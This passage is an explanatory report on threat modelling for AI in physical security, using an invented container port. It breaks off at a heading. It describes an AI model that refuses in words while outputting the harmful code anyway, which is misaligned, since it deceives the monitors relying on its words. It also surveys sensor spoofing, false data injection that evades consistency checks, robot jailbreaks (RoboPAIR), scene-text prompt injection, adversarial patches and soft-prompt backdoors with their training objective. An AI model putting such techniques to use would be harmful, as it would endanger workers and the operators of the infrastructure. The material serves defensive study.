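# Threat modelling for AI systems in physical and cyber-physical security

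## What is a threat model, and what changes when AI acts on the physical world?

Threat modelling is a structured way to work out how someone could make a system go wrong, who might do it and how to respond. The resulting document, called a threat model, describes the system, the threats to it, the writers' assumptions and their planned responses. Software engineers developed much of the practice for programs and networks, with aids such as STRIDE, a list of six kinds of software threat. People who guard nuclear plants and other high-value sites worked separately, starting from a "design basis threat", the agreed description of the adversary that a site's protection must withstand. AI now concerns both professions because it is used to monitor fences, steer vehicles and help run power networks. A computer fault in these systems can injure people, and someone who can physically reach the equipment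 can cause such a fault.

The running example is an invented container port. Cameras along its fence feed AI video analytics, software that detects people and vehicles and alerts the guards. A language model reads work orders and directs the driverless vehicles that carry containers across the yard. The port's own electrical substation powers the cranes, the lights and the refrigerated containers.

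### The basic terms

An asset is anything the defender wants to keep from harm. At the port, that means first the dock workers, then the cranes, the cargo and the ability to unload ships. A threat source is the person, group, AI system or circumstance from which harm could start. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, lists sources ranging from hostile governments and disgruntled employees to natural disasters and human error. Disasters and errors involve no malice, but they are worth including because they can reveal harm that an attacker could cause on purpose. If a tired dispatcher can send a vehicle into a walkway by mistake, somebody who can imitate the dispatcher can probably do it deliberately.

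A vulnerability is a weakness that lets a threat source do damage, such as a camera blinded by low sun every evening or a maintenance password shared by six contractors. The consequence is the damage, measured in injuries, hours of downtime or money. Risk combines how likely an event is with how bad it would be.

An attack path is the sequence of steps from an entry point to the harm. One path to a blackout at the port starts at a hole in the fence and ends at a substation cabinet, while another starts with a contractor's remote login. A blended attack combines digital and physical steps in a single path.

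Along the way, an attacker crosses trust boundaries, where data or people pass from a less trusted area to a more trusted one. The port's fence is a trust boundary, and so is the firewall between its offices and its control network. A less visible one is the point where the text of a shipping company's work order enters the language model. *Securing AI Agents in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Hatami, Pham and colleagues, 2026) places such boundaries at an AI agent's inputs, at the software tools it can call and at its messages to other agents. Assessors miss these boundaries partly because they don't appear on a site plan.

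### Four questions

Fifteen practitioners wrote the Threat Modeling Manifesto, a short statement of values and principles that does not prescribe a method. The manifesto reduces threat modeling to four questions. Adam Shostack, one of the fifteen, had introduced these questions in an earlier book, *Threat Modeling: Designing for Security*, according to a Tufts University guide.

Answering *What are we working on?* requires a description of the system. According to a University of Wisconsin text on software security, this description should cover the users, the active components, the data and the trust boundaries. For the port, it also needs facts that no software diagram would include, such as the stopping distance of a loaded vehicle and how long a guard takes to reach the substation.

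Answering *What can go wrong?* produces the threats, each with a source, a path and a consequence. The Threat Modeling Manifesto warns here against a "tendency to overfocus", meaning too much attention to one adversary, asset or technique and too little to the whole.

Answering *What are we going to do about it?* turns the list into decisions. The port can redesign the system to remove the threat, add a safeguard, pass the cost to an insurer, or accept the risk and record who accepted it. Stopping at the list is a common failing, which the Manifesto calls "admiration for the problem".

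Shostack (2024) words the last question as "Did we do a good job?" in *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, while the Manifesto has "good enough". AI makes either version harder to answer. According to a commentary in Infosecurity Magazine, a generative model's results don't reproduce from one trial to the next, so a tester can offer only statistical assurance where older software allowed a definite fix. Suppose the port's yard model routes 1,000 test vehicles without producing a dangerous route. At 95% confidence, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, or six dangerous routes a day for a port making 2,000 moves daily. That calculation also assumes that the tests resemble ordinary traffic, so it doesn't cover attackers, who look for inputs that don't.

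### Safety, security and the machines in between

The Manifesto's definition of threat modelling covers "security and privacy characteristics" and mentions safety only when discussing who should do the threat modelling. Safety means protection from physical harm, whatever the cause, while security means protection from deliberate interference. Leaving safety out of the definition hardly matters for office software, but it does matter at a port.

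Official usage is a little narrower. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written by nine agencies from seven countries, including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), uses "security" to mean the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information. A port needs the wider meaning, because under this definition a man who climbs the fence would not have breached security, though one who throws a coat over a camera might affect availability.

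Safety and security can also conflict, as NIST acknowledges. A gate that locks when the power fails keeps thieves out, but it also traps workers inside if there is a fire. For industrial systems, NIST usually ranks safety first, then integrity and availability, then confidentiality.

Several overlapping names describe the machinery:

- A **cyber-physical system** is one in which computers sense and control a physical process.
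- **Operational technology (OT)** is the hardware and software that monitor and control industrial equipment. NIST's definition takes in building automation and physical access control, so the port's card readers belong to it along with the substation's relays.
- A **programmable logic controller (PLC)** is a rugged computer that reads sensors and drives equipment such as pumps and valves.
- **Embodied AI** perceives and acts through a machine such as a robot, drone or vehicle.

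A cyber-physical system does not need to contain AI, and many run well on fixed logic, as the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory (2026) notes in *Physical AI*, a monograph on AI that acts in the physical world. AI can also have physical effects without a body. The team gives the example of a traffic-management system that reads detectors across a city and changes the signal timings, and an assessor who looked only for robots would miss such a system.

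### From sensor to world and back

All these systems operate in a closed loop, meaning that the output affects the next input. On one of the port's yard vehicles, a camera or laser scanner measures the surroundings. A model turns the measurements into an estimate, such as a person twelve metres ahead, and selects an action. A controller converts the action into electrical signals, and an actuator such as a brake or a motor carries it out. The sensor then measures the changed surroundings, and the loop repeats.

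Interference can enter the loop at several points. NIST's list of possible incidents fits the loop fairly well: blocked or delayed data, unauthorised changes to commands or alarm thresholds, and false information that hides a change from operators or prompts them to do the wrong thing. NIST lists interference with safety systems separately because it can remove the last protection for human life.

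Time constraints also rule out some defences. Hatami and colleagues describe a protective relay in a power grid that works on a 4-millisecond cycle. One technique for detecting forged recordings examines traces of the mains frequency in the audio or video, and needs 15 to 20 seconds of signal. The relay would complete 3,750 to 5,000 cycles in that time. The technique may still help to authenticate an operator's spoken command, but it is too slow to use within the relay's cycle.

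CISA and its partner agencies observe that predictive models typically work close to the equipment, while language models typically work in business networks, on data that has left the control network. They add that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for OT. The port has placed its language model closer to the machinery than is usual. If the port's engineers follow this advice, the model may choose a vehicle's destination, but a separate, simpler system will decide when to brake.

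Three things set this loop apart from office software.

**An attacker can alter the inputs without touching a computer.** Sensor spoofing means making a sensor report something false by manipulating its signal or surroundings. For example, a heat source beside a thermometer can produce a false reading even though the thermometer's software is working correctly. Encryption and passwords protect a measurement only after the sensor has taken it. In effect, the port's outermost trust boundary is in the air in front of each lens, partly over land that the port doesn't own. Hatami and colleagues add that generative models can now synthesise physically consistent camera, thermal and laser-scanner data, which gets past anomaly detectors better than a replayed recording would.

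**Outputs may be irreversible.** *Physical AI* notes that physical systems generally have no exact and inexpensive reset, and gives the examples of a spilled chemical, a damaged component and a contaminated sample. In an office, an administrator can usually restore a damaged database from a backup, although some failures, such as a leaked medical record, are also permanent. A planner should therefore check whether the system could recover from the result of each action, as well as whether the action is likely to succeed. Irreversibility also shifts a threat model's effort from detection and clean-up towards prevention, because an alert that arrives after a collision is too late to protect the person who was hit.

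**Shutting down may be dangerous.** An office that suspects an intrusion can unplug the server and lose a day's work. A yard vehicle can stop harmlessly in an open lane but is a hazard if it stops on a rail crossing. A substation that disconnects itself may save its transformers but leave a container hanging from a crane. Every machine therefore needs a defined safe state, the condition it should enter when nobody can control it reliably, and the right state may depend on where the machine is. NIST recommends reducing automation in stages, first involving operators more closely and then switching to manual operation.

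AI complicates the retreat to manual control. CISA and its partners expect any AI integration to create new failure states, and they want owners to plan how to bypass or replace the AI when it fails. They also warn that staff who rely on AI may lose the manual skills this fallback requires. An attacker who only wants to close the port can do so by triggering the safe state. Designers can make this attack harder by making the trigger less sensitive, but that increases the chance of injury.

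### Three ways AI enters a threat model

In April 2024 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) issued guidelines on AI for the owners of critical infrastructure, which sorted the risks into three types. Industrial Cyber's *US DHS delivers safety and security guidelines to secure critical infrastructure* lists "attacks using AI", attacks on the AI that infrastructure depends on, and malfunctions that can happen without an attacker because of flaws in how an AI tool was planned, built or operated.

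The DHS categories came from risk assessments by the agencies responsible for the country's 16 infrastructure sectors. Those agencies reported more than 150 beneficial uses of AI, mostly predictive and mostly in functions that were already partly automated. Physical security was one of the ten categories of use. "Attacks using AI" included physical attacks from the start. SecurityWeek gave the definition as the use of AI to enhance, plan or scale physical attacks or cyber compromises.

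One incident can involve all three roles. Suppose a thief uses a chatbot to write a convincing false work order. The port's language model treats a sentence in the order as an instruction (prompt injection) and sends a vehicle down a closed lane. The vehicle hits a barrier because its designers assumed the lane would always be clear and left out an independent stop. An assessor who files this only under "attack on AI" will fix the model but not the vehicle. The categories work better when the assessor reviews the whole system once for each. The third category is also limited, because DHS had malfunctions in mind, not AI systems that work against their operators' intentions.

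No single document seems to have replaced the guidelines, which DHS developed under President Biden's Executive Order 14110 (Digital Policy Alert, *Adopted DHS's Safety and Security Guidelines for Critical Infrastructure Owners and Operators*). DHS then added a framework dividing responsibilities among cloud providers, AI developers and infrastructure owners (Security Today, *DHS Releases Framework for Safe, Secure Deployment of AI in Critical Infrastructure*, 2024). President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025. CISA (2025) now marks its 2023–2024 AI roadmap as an archive copy.

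The main current guidance is the nine agencies' document of December 2025. It is voluntary, and its treatment of sensors, controllers and fallback is more practical than the DHS text's. It is also narrower, because it is about AI that owners install in their own OT and mentions AI as an attacker's tool only in passing. Later US activity has been scattered. An executive order of June 2026, summarised in the Rural Health Information Hub's *EOP* (2026), directs DHS to help infrastructure operators obtain AI-enabled cybersecurity tools. Geller (2026) reported in *CISA promises proactive critical infrastructure defense in new strategic plan* that the agency's plan that October mentions AI only briefly, and a week later, in *As the White House touts its AI task force* (2026), that CISA is absent from the task force.

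The most likely successor is at NIST, which began revising its OT security guide in January 2026, according to its *Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026). *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) proposes a companion for all critical infrastructure sectors to NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, the institute's general guide to managing AI risks. The plan covers graceful degradation and fail-safe operation. Its examples include autonomous vehicles and plant-monitoring systems hardened against adversarial inputs, so the companion would cover two of the port's three systems. The note gives no date for a draft.

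## How can an attacker deceive the sensors an AI system relies on?

An attacker can interfere with a measurement in the scene, in the physical signal on its way into the sensor, or in the data afterwards. For example, an intruder approaching a camera on the port's fence can change the scene by wearing a printed pattern that can cause the person detector to miss him, or change the signal by shining a lamp into the lens. If he already has access to the port's network, he can replace the video after the camera has recorded it. Engineers call tampering with the data false data injection, and they call the other two attacks sensor spoofing. A digital signature on the video would expose only the replaced recording.

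### Cameras: printed patterns and blinding light

An image model turns pixel values into scores, such as 0.93 for "stop sign", and reports an object when the score passes a threshold. Small changes to many pixels can add up to a large change in the score, even if a person sees only an oddly decorated sign. Researchers use software to search for such changes, usually on a model they can inspect, and then test whether the printed result also fools one whose internals they can't see.

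A simpler attack is to blind the camera with strong light, infrared light or a laser, which distorts the image itself. *SoK*, a survey of 121 papers on attacks against vehicle sensors (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), notes that light attacks are less effective when the object is close, because it fills more of the picture. Blinding also visibly degrades the image, so an operator is more likely to notice it than a printed pattern, which leaves the image sharp.

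*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful attack of this type on a commercial car's sign recognition, but did not establish how many other cars were vulnerable. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four production cars in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025. They rebuilt three published attacks that hide a sign from the camera, then drove each car at 5 mph towards a stop sign or a speed-limit sign from about 50 metres away. The tests took place on sunny afternoons in an empty rooftop car park. All the cars recognised the clean signs every time. The attacks worked in 2 of 30 combinations of attack, sign and car (6.67%), compared with an average success rate of 51.6% in the original papers.

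Both successes involved the stop sign and the same car, and with that combination the stickers worked in all three runs. This is a small sample, and a sticker that works 70% of the time would also succeed in all three runs about a third of the time.

Wang and colleagues think the cars' memory explains much of the gap. Three of the four cars stored a sign after seeing it for one second, and kept it in memory for at least a minute after the testers hid it, until the car passed the spot. A hiding attack on such a car must therefore work throughout the approach. Suppose a car has 20 independent chances to recognise a sign, and a sticker spoils each with probability 0.9. The sticker hides the sign in only 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, of approaches. Because of the same memory, a fake sign with a 0.1 probability of being recognised at each chance would register in about 88% of approaches. When Wang and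 colleagues rescored earlier hiding attacks to account for this memory, some reported success rates of roughly 50% to 90% fell to 6.6% or less.

But memory can't be the whole explanation, because the one car without it resisted all six stickers the team tried on it, and the car that failed had it. Differences between the researchers' models and the manufacturers' probably matter too.

### LiDAR: false laser returns

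A LiDAR is a laser scanner that fires a pulse, times the echo and computes the distance as half the travel time multiplied by the speed of light, so an echo after 267 nanoseconds means an object 40 metres away. The receiver can't distinguish the scanner's own light from an attacker's. A well-timed pulse from an attacker can therefore create a point where nothing exists, and a flood of pulses can drown out real echoes, making a pedestrian disappear from the point cloud, the set of 3D points the scanner produces. According to *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026), false points are statistically indistinguishable from real ones in the point cloud alone.

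Researchers had previously done this only to parked or very slow vehicles, from at most 15 metres away. In 2025 Sato, Suzuki and colleagues extended the range to 110 metres in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*. They put their equipment beside a private road, placed a pedestrian ten metres from the equipment, and drove a car with a roof-mounted LiDAR towards them. At 60 km/h, the detector missed the pedestrian at least 96% of the time at every distance from 70 metres down to 20 metres. Twenty metres is about the braking distance at that speed, excluding reaction time. Without the attack, the detector found the pedestrian 76% to 100% of the time over the same stretch.

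No driving software was steering in those runs. The team tested a vehicle controlled by such software only at 5 and 15 km/h. At 5 km/h, the attack caused it to hit an inflatable mock car, whereas without the attack it had stopped seven metres short. At 15 km/h, it stopped in front of a nonexistent wall and stayed there for as long as the attack lasted. The low speeds limit how far the results apply to motorways, but matter less for a container yard. A phantom wall would also be a convenient way to trigger a yard vehicle's safe state and block a lane.

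Some newer LiDARs fire pulses in pairs with a varying gap and reject echoes with the wrong gap, a feature called pulse fingerprinting. Sato and colleagues report that their attack on one such model at 60 km/h always succeeded beyond 40 metres. Between 20 and 30 metres they report 50% success, but the detector found the pedestrian only 49% of the time without an attack, so the attack seems to have added nothing at that range. The effect was real from 50 to 70 metres, where the detector never missed the pedestrian without an attack.

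*A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* (Nonaka, Matsuno and colleagues, 2026) presents a prototype chip for a LiDAR that varies the relative strength of the two pulses as well as the gap between them. Both pulses travel the same path to the same object, so they weaken by the same proportion and the ratio of their strengths doesn't change. An attacker must therefore match the ratio and the gap, both of which are unpredictable. With a pedestrian at 40 metres and the attack running, the share of successful measurements rose from 0% to 73%.

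That experiment took place indoors, and the team applied the check afterwards to two recorded scans, so it doesn't yet show that the chip can reject false pulses in real time. Sato and colleagues also point out that the extra pulses in more elaborate codes need more laser power, which may harm people's eyes.

*Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) describes how a flat mirror can redirect a LiDAR scanner's beams, hiding a real object or creating a phantom one without any electronics. Pulse codes are unlikely to help against this attack, because the returning light is the LiDAR's own and would presumably carry the correct code.

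Many vehicles also use LiDAR to locate themselves by matching each scan to a stored map. In tests on real ground vehicles, *SLAMSpoof* (2025) found that spoofing caused position errors of more than 4.2 metres, greater than the width of a typical lane, in three popular matching methods.

### Counterfeit satellites and misleading sounds

GPS satellites orbit about 20,000 kilometres up, so their signals are weak when they arrive and a nearby transmitter can overpower them. *Deep Sequence-to-Sequence Models for GNSS Spoofing Detection* (2025) distinguishes two forms of deliberate interference, jamming and spoofing. Jamming blocks the signal and leaves the receiver without a position, which a vehicle can detect. Spoofing supplies counterfeit signals that cause the receiver to calculate the wrong position, speed or time. Civilian GPS signals typically carry no authentication, so the receiver has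 few ways to verify them.

Spoofing is already common at sea. *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore* (Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues, 2026) examined the positions that more than 367,000 vessels broadcast between late November 2024 and early February 2025. It found 31 persistent hotspots of impossible movement, at least 22 of them with strong evidence of spoofing. One was in the Red Sea, where the container ship *MSC Antonia* ran aground in May 2025 after a spoofing incident and was stuck for more than five weeks. None of this involved AI, but an AI system that plans a port's crane work from ships' reported positions would rely on the same broadcasts.

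Sound can deceive many accelerometers and gyroscopes because they detect movement through a tiny mass on springs. Sound at the mass's resonant frequency, the pitch at which it vibrates most easily, sets it swinging, and the electronics record the vibration as motion. *Siren Song* (2025), which used sound to disturb position tracking in virtual and augmented reality headsets, models the sensor's reading as the true acceleration plus a false acceleration from the sound.

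A steady tone makes the reading of a gyroscope, which measures rotation, swing between positive and negative, according to *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2019). A drone that balances itself using those readings will correct for tilts that never happened. *Security and Privacy in the Emerging Cyber-Physical World* (2021) describes how researchers crashed their own drone this way.

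Acoustic attacks on motion sensors are difficult outside the laboratory. Zhang and colleagues report that the sound source must be close and well aligned, and that background noise, mounting and shielding all reduce the effect. Some flight controllers also carry several motion sensors with different resonant frequencies, so that a single tone won't disturb them all. For the port's yard vehicles, acoustic attacks probably deserve a lower priority than interference with LiDAR or GPS.

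### Deceiving AI that stands guard

Printed patterns fool person detectors in the same way that they fool systems that read road signs, in this case by pushing the score for "person" below the alarm threshold. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Embodied AI*, a survey of more than 500 papers, name surveillance failure as one of the real-world dangers of such attacks. The physical attacks they list include AdvT (2020), a pattern printed on a T-shirt.

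Hiding a person with a patterned garment is harder than deceiving a sensor with a sticker, because cloth folds and the person's angle to the camera changes as he walks. How much harder depends on the alarm rule. Suppose a pattern hides an intruder in 95% of video frames and the software examines 60 frames while he crosses the fence. If one detection raises the alarm, he gets through unnoticed about 5% of the time. If the software waits for three detections in a row, to reduce false alarms, he gets through about 99% of the time. These figures are only illustrative because they treat frames as independent, and a pose that hides him in one frame will probably hide him in the next. Even so, the choice of alarm rule is a security decision. Its effect on the rest of the site's protection depends on how quickly guards can respond, which the section on physical security engineering covers.

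The 2021 survey that described the drone crash also reports an attack in which sound disturbed a security camera recorder's hard disk and caused permanent loss of footage.

Face and voice checks compare a sample with a stored record and accept it if the two are similar enough. An attacker can hold a synthetic face up to the camera or feed synthetic video into the connection behind it, where the lens and lighting don't affect it. Li and colleagues describe an attack called HitM that intercepts camera data before the computer's operating system processes it. Hatami and colleagues include faked surveillance feeds and cloned operators' voices among the threats to cyber-physical systems. They also warn that detectors trained on images from older generators do worse on images from newer ones, so a detector may become less effective after passing its acceptance test, even if nobody changes it.

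Their survey describes two other defences. Liveness tests look for signs that a real person is present, and challenges ask for something unpredictable, such as repeating a phrase. A voice generator that works in real time could probably repeat the phrase too. The port would be safer if a familiar voice were never enough to open a gate or move a crane, and staff rang back on a known number. For recorded footage, signed records of origin and editing can show whether a file came from the right camera. They don't show whether the scene was staged, or whether it contained words that an AI model would read as an instruction, a problem the next section covers.

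### Why laboratory success often fades

Zhang and colleagues give several reasons, besides the sign memory found in production cars, why attacks are harder in practice. Attackers rarely know the exact sensors and software in the target, although many published attacks assume they do. Weather, glare and vibration blur a carefully computed pattern. Many attacks must also succeed over several consecutive frames, because tracking software ignores brief errors. A false object must usually appear close to a vehicle to cause hard braking, but LiDAR spoofing is hardest at close range, where real objects produce dense points.

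The software around a model also affects how dangerous an attack is. Researchers have misled the neural network that Apollo, an open-source driving system, uses to predict where other vehicles will go. But Apollo uses that network only when the other vehicle is close and the road lacks clear lane markings, so testing the network alone would overstate the danger.

The largest gap in the evidence is the shortage of tests against sensor fusion, which combines data from several sensors. Of the 59 attacks on object detection or localisation that Zhang and colleagues reviewed, researchers had tested only 4 against it. The other 55 might fail against a vehicle that uses fusion, or somebody might adapt them to defeat it.

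Applying a standard discount to laboratory results would be a mistake. The two stickers that worked on a production car used methods that had succeeded 18.9% and 46.1% of the time on unfamiliar models in their original papers, but they worked every time on that car. Better aiming equipment raised the speed at which LiDAR attacks worked from 5 to 60 km/h. A buyer of video analytics or driverless vehicles learns more from testing the product on their own site than from an average across papers.

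### When the readings agree and are still false

One defence is to check whether related readings are consistent. For example, if meters on two pipes read 40 and 60 units of water, a third meter on the larger pipe they feed should read 100.

| Readings | Pipe A | Pipe B | Total meter | A + B minus total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 40 | 60 | 100 | 0 |
| One altered | 50 | 60 | 100 | 10 |
| Two altered | 50 | 60 | 110 | 0 |

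An attacker who changes one reading creates a detectable mismatch of 10, though it doesn't show which meter is wrong. Also changing the total removes the mismatch.

Liu, Ning and Reiter proved the general result for linear checks in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* (2009). Let x be the true state of the system, here the two flows, and let a matrix H give the reading each meter should show for any state. The readings are then z = Hx + e, where e is measurement noise. A control centre calculates the state x̂ that best fits the readings and raises an alarm if the size of the mismatch, z − Hx̂, exceeds a threshold.

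Suppose an attacker adds Hc to the readings, where c is any error he wants in the control centre's estimate. The estimate moves to x̂ + c, and the new mismatch is (z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c). This equals the original mismatch, z − Hx̂, so readings that would have passed the check still pass. For the pipes, H has the rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). An error of c = (10, 0) requires changes of (10, 0, 10), which are the changes in the last row of the table.

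The altered readings are what accurate meters would show if 50 and 60 units were flowing. An AI anomaly detector that receives only those three numbers can detect the attack no better than the formula can, unless 50 is itself an unusual value.

The attacker needs to know the system's layout and control the right meters, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that both are difficult. But in simulations of a test network with 1,122 meters, altering ten was usually enough to introduce a chosen error into one variable. Their proof covers a simplified, linear model of power flow, and in the full nonlinear model the changes might not cancel exactly.

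The algebra also helps the defender decide which meters to protect. If the engineers secure only the total meter, an attacker can still add 10 to pipe A's reading and subtract 10 from pipe B's without being detected. If they secure the total meter and one pipe's meter, the attacker can no longer make a hidden change, because two trustworthy readings determine both flows. In general, the protected meters must be enough on their own to determine the whole state. The same rule could be applied at the port's substation, to the meters on the incoming supply and on the feeders to the cranes, lights and refrigerated containers.

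### What independent sensors and physical models add

An independent sensor helps because the attacker has to deceive it separately. If false laser pulses erase a pedestrian from the LiDAR data, a camera may still detect him. Vehicles can check their position in a similar way. *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) compares the position from LiDAR with one calculated from the vehicle's motion sensors, which a laser can't reach. This method detected the spoofing and reduced the resulting position error.

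Sensors can also depend on each other in less obvious ways. If two meters share a network and a maintenance password, an attacker who gains access to one can also tamper with the other. An oddly shaped object can deceive camera and LiDAR together. Some vehicles use GPS to correct distortions in their LiDAR data, so false satellite signals could affect both. Combining sensors also requires their data to be synchronised. When Zhang and colleagues delayed the LiDAR data by one second in a recorded driving scene, a detector that combined it with camera images missed a vehicle ten metres ahead. The rule for combining sensors also affects which attacks are easier. A vehicle that brakes when either sensor reports a person is hard to trick into hitting someone, but an attacker can stop it by making one sensor detect a person who isn't there. Requiring both sensors to agree makes false stops harder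 to cause, but hiding a person from one sensor is then enough to prevent braking.

Physical models add knowledge of how the equipment can behave over time. In the pipe example, water arriving at 110 units instead of 100 should fill a tank downstream faster, so an attacker would also have to falsify the tank's level and keep the false readings consistent for hours. Raymaker and colleagues applied the same idea to ships. They flagged a vessel if it reported a speed above 60 knots, a position on land, or a position more than 5 kilometres from the one predicted by its recent course. They then looked for many vessels failing these checks at once, which distinguished regional spoofing from one ship's faulty transmitter.

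The team kept the 5-kilometre margin wide because ordinary errors can reach hundreds of metres, and a narrow margin would have produced false alarms. A margin that wide would not protect a yard vehicle, which may already be in a walkway when it is four metres out of place. Any model needs some tolerance, and an attacker who moves the reported position slowly can stay inside it. Motion sensors could expose the false position, but they accumulate small errors of their own, so a slow enough drift can look like normal wear or noise.

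Nonaka and colleagues observe that software that flags a LiDAR attack can't recover a real echo that false pulses have replaced. The vehicle must then choose a response without reliable LiDAR data on whether a person is ahead. Slowing down and switching to a separate sensor, such as a contact bumper or a short-range radar, may let it check for a person before it has to stop on the rail crossing.

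## How do attacks on a robot's AI turn into dangerous movement?

A language model produces only text, so a harmful answer can't injure anyone until other software turns it into motion. Robot builders connect the model's output to the robot's movement in two main ways, which expose different parts of the robot to an attacker.

### Two routes from a request to a motor

In one design, a language model acts as a planner, taking a request such as "wash dishes" and writing a list of actions from a skill library, a fixed set of routines such as "find", "grab" and "walk to". Separate control software then works out how to move the joints or wheels. The port's yard system follows this design, with the language model picking a destination and other software doing the driving. An engineer or another program can read the plan before the machine moves.

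A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes in camera images and an instruction and outputs the movement directly, for example the next few centimetres of a gripper's path. Developers don't have to write a routine for each task, but a change in the image can change the movement without producing a plan that anyone could inspect.

| Where the attacker gets in | Effect on a planner | Effect on a VLA |
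|---|---|---|
| Spoken or typed request | A harmful plan made of permitted actions | A different movement |
| Text or patterns in the scene | A false instruction or a false description of the surroundings | A different movement |
| Training data | A hidden trigger that produces the attacker's plan | A hidden trigger that produces the attacker's movement |
| Skill library | A familiar action name that runs different code | Usually none, because there is no library |
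| Wireless link | Commands that bypass the planner | Commands that bypass the model |
| Update or cloud service | Altered software on many robots at once | The same |

### Harmful requests

Jailbreaking means wording a request so that a model does something its safety training should prevent. *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots* (2024) introduced RoboPAIR, a program that automates the search for such wordings. It builds on PAIR, a method for stress-testing chatbots. In PAIR, one language model writes a prompt, the target model answers it, and a third model scores the answer from one to ten. The first model then uses the score to write a better prompt.

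The survey *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026) reports high success rates for RoboPAIR, but adds that such methods need a lot of computing and considerable access to the target. *MuTRAP* (Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues, 2025) lists RoboPAIR and BadRobot, another jailbreak from 2024, among the attacks that researchers had already carried out on physical robots.

The survey also describes a failure that chatbots don't have, in which a model may refuse a command in words but still output the code that carries it out. A monitor that read only the model's words would record a refusal while the arm moved.

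*Взлом? Не, просто поговорили — и робопес Unitree напал на человека* (Antipov, 2026) reports a demonstration at Black Hat USA 2026 in which talking to a Unitree Go2 robot dog was enough to make it attack a person. The staged demonstration shows that the attack is possible, but not how often it works.

A more basic weakness of filtering requests for harmful language is that an instruction with no harmful words can still lead to a hazardous action, as Feng, Zhang and colleagues point out in *From bits to atoms* (2026). For example, a routine order to send a container down lane 4 becomes dangerous if a crew is repairing the lane.

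### Text and patterns in the scene

A robot that can read may act on text placed in front of it. At a Taiwanese security conference in 2026, the robot security company VicOne showed a VLA-controlled robot dog that made a heart gesture when it saw a picture of a smiling woman. iThome's *當Physical AI走進現實* (2026) reports that when a researcher placed a printed flyer containing combat-related words in front of the picture, the dog threw a punch instead. VicOne had trained the dog for the show and sells protection against such attacks, so this too was a demonstration rather than a measurement.

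Printed patterns work on VLAs as they do on person detectors, and for VLAs there are some controlled trials. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026) tested a real robot on two tasks, running each task 50 times with the attack and 50 times without it. The attack cut the robot's success rate from 72% to 12% at putting a bottle into a pot, and from 58% to 8% at moving a toy tiger between bowls. It needed partial knowledge of the model and a recording of the start of the robot's movement, which would be hard for a stranger at the port's fence to get.

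*Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) tested a printed-patch attack on OpenVLA, a freely available VLA, mostly in simulation. With full access to the model, the attack made every task fail. Without that access, the failure rate was 86.0% in one setting and 79.3% in another that imitated a physical patch. But the robot failed 23.5% of tasks with no patch and 39.5% with a harmless patch in view, so about half of the failures in the imitated-patch setting might have happened with any sticker.

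More cameras don't necessarily make a robot safer. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities* (2026) placed an adversarial object in a robot's workspace and found that the robot's task success fell by 14.3% to 18.6% when one camera could see the object, and by 31.2% to 39.9% when three could. A camera on the robot's wrist was more vulnerable than one overhead, probably because it supplied more of the information needed for the task. All the cameras fed one model, and a single object could mislead it through several of them, so they were not independent safeguards.

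Most of these experiments count an attack as successful if the robot fails its task. Such a failure can be harmless, as when a bottle misses the pot, and the studies don't measure how often one would lead to dangerous movement. *Hidden in Plain Sight* comes closer to demonstrating dangerous movement because its attack controlled where the robot went. A printed patch drove a real Franka robot arm to a chosen position and held it there. The arm resumed its work when the researchers removed the patch and froze again when they put it back. Freezing is usually harmless for an arm, but it would be dangerous for a yard vehicle on the rail crossing.

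### Poisoned training

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker trains into a model and later activates with a trigger, such as an unusual word. Al Nahian and colleagues at Binghamton University built one for robot planners without altering the main language model. Many robots use a general model on a central server and adapt it to their own work with a soft prompt, a short set of trained numbers that the software adds to each request. To plant the backdoor in the soft prompt, an attacker only needs to supply its training data or gain access to the training process.

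The training minimises the sum of two errors:

L(F(x), y) + L(F(x′), y′)

Here F is the language model and L measures how far its plan is from the desired one. The desired plan is the correct one, y, for an ordinary request x, and the attacker's plan, y′, for x′, which is the same request with a trigger word added. A model that keeps both terms small behaves normally until the trigger appears.

Al Nahian and colleagues tested seven models with two triggers each. The triggers produced the harmful plan 97.3% to 100% of the time, while the planners behaved correctly on 99.4% to 100% of ordinary requests. All five models tested in a household simulator had a slightly higher average success rate on six everyday tasks after the poisoning. A buyer who tested such a planner with ordinary requests would find nothing wrong.

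These percentages describe only written plans. The team also ran a poisoned planner on a UR5e robot arm. When asked to serve an apple, the arm picked up a toy knife and made a cutting motion at a toy hand. The team gives no success rate for the arm. The figures may not carry over to the much larger models now in use, because all seven models had 8 billion parameters or fewer and the two trained for step-by-step reasoning were slightly more resistant.

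The attacker also needs access twice, first to the model's training and then to put the trigger into a request. At the port, a dishonest contractor could tune the yard model and later submit a work order containing the trigger word.

Defenders may be able to find the backdoor by testing unusual words, because words other than the triggers sometimes set it off. With ten triggers in the model, other words in a trigger's place set off the harmful plan up to 2.5% of the time. At that upper rate, a tester who tried 100 unusual words would have about a 92% chance of setting it off at least once, if each attempt were independent. With simpler methods of choosing triggers, this rate reached 71.6%, so almost any test with odd words would have exposed the backdoor.

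### Taking over the robot without fooling the AI

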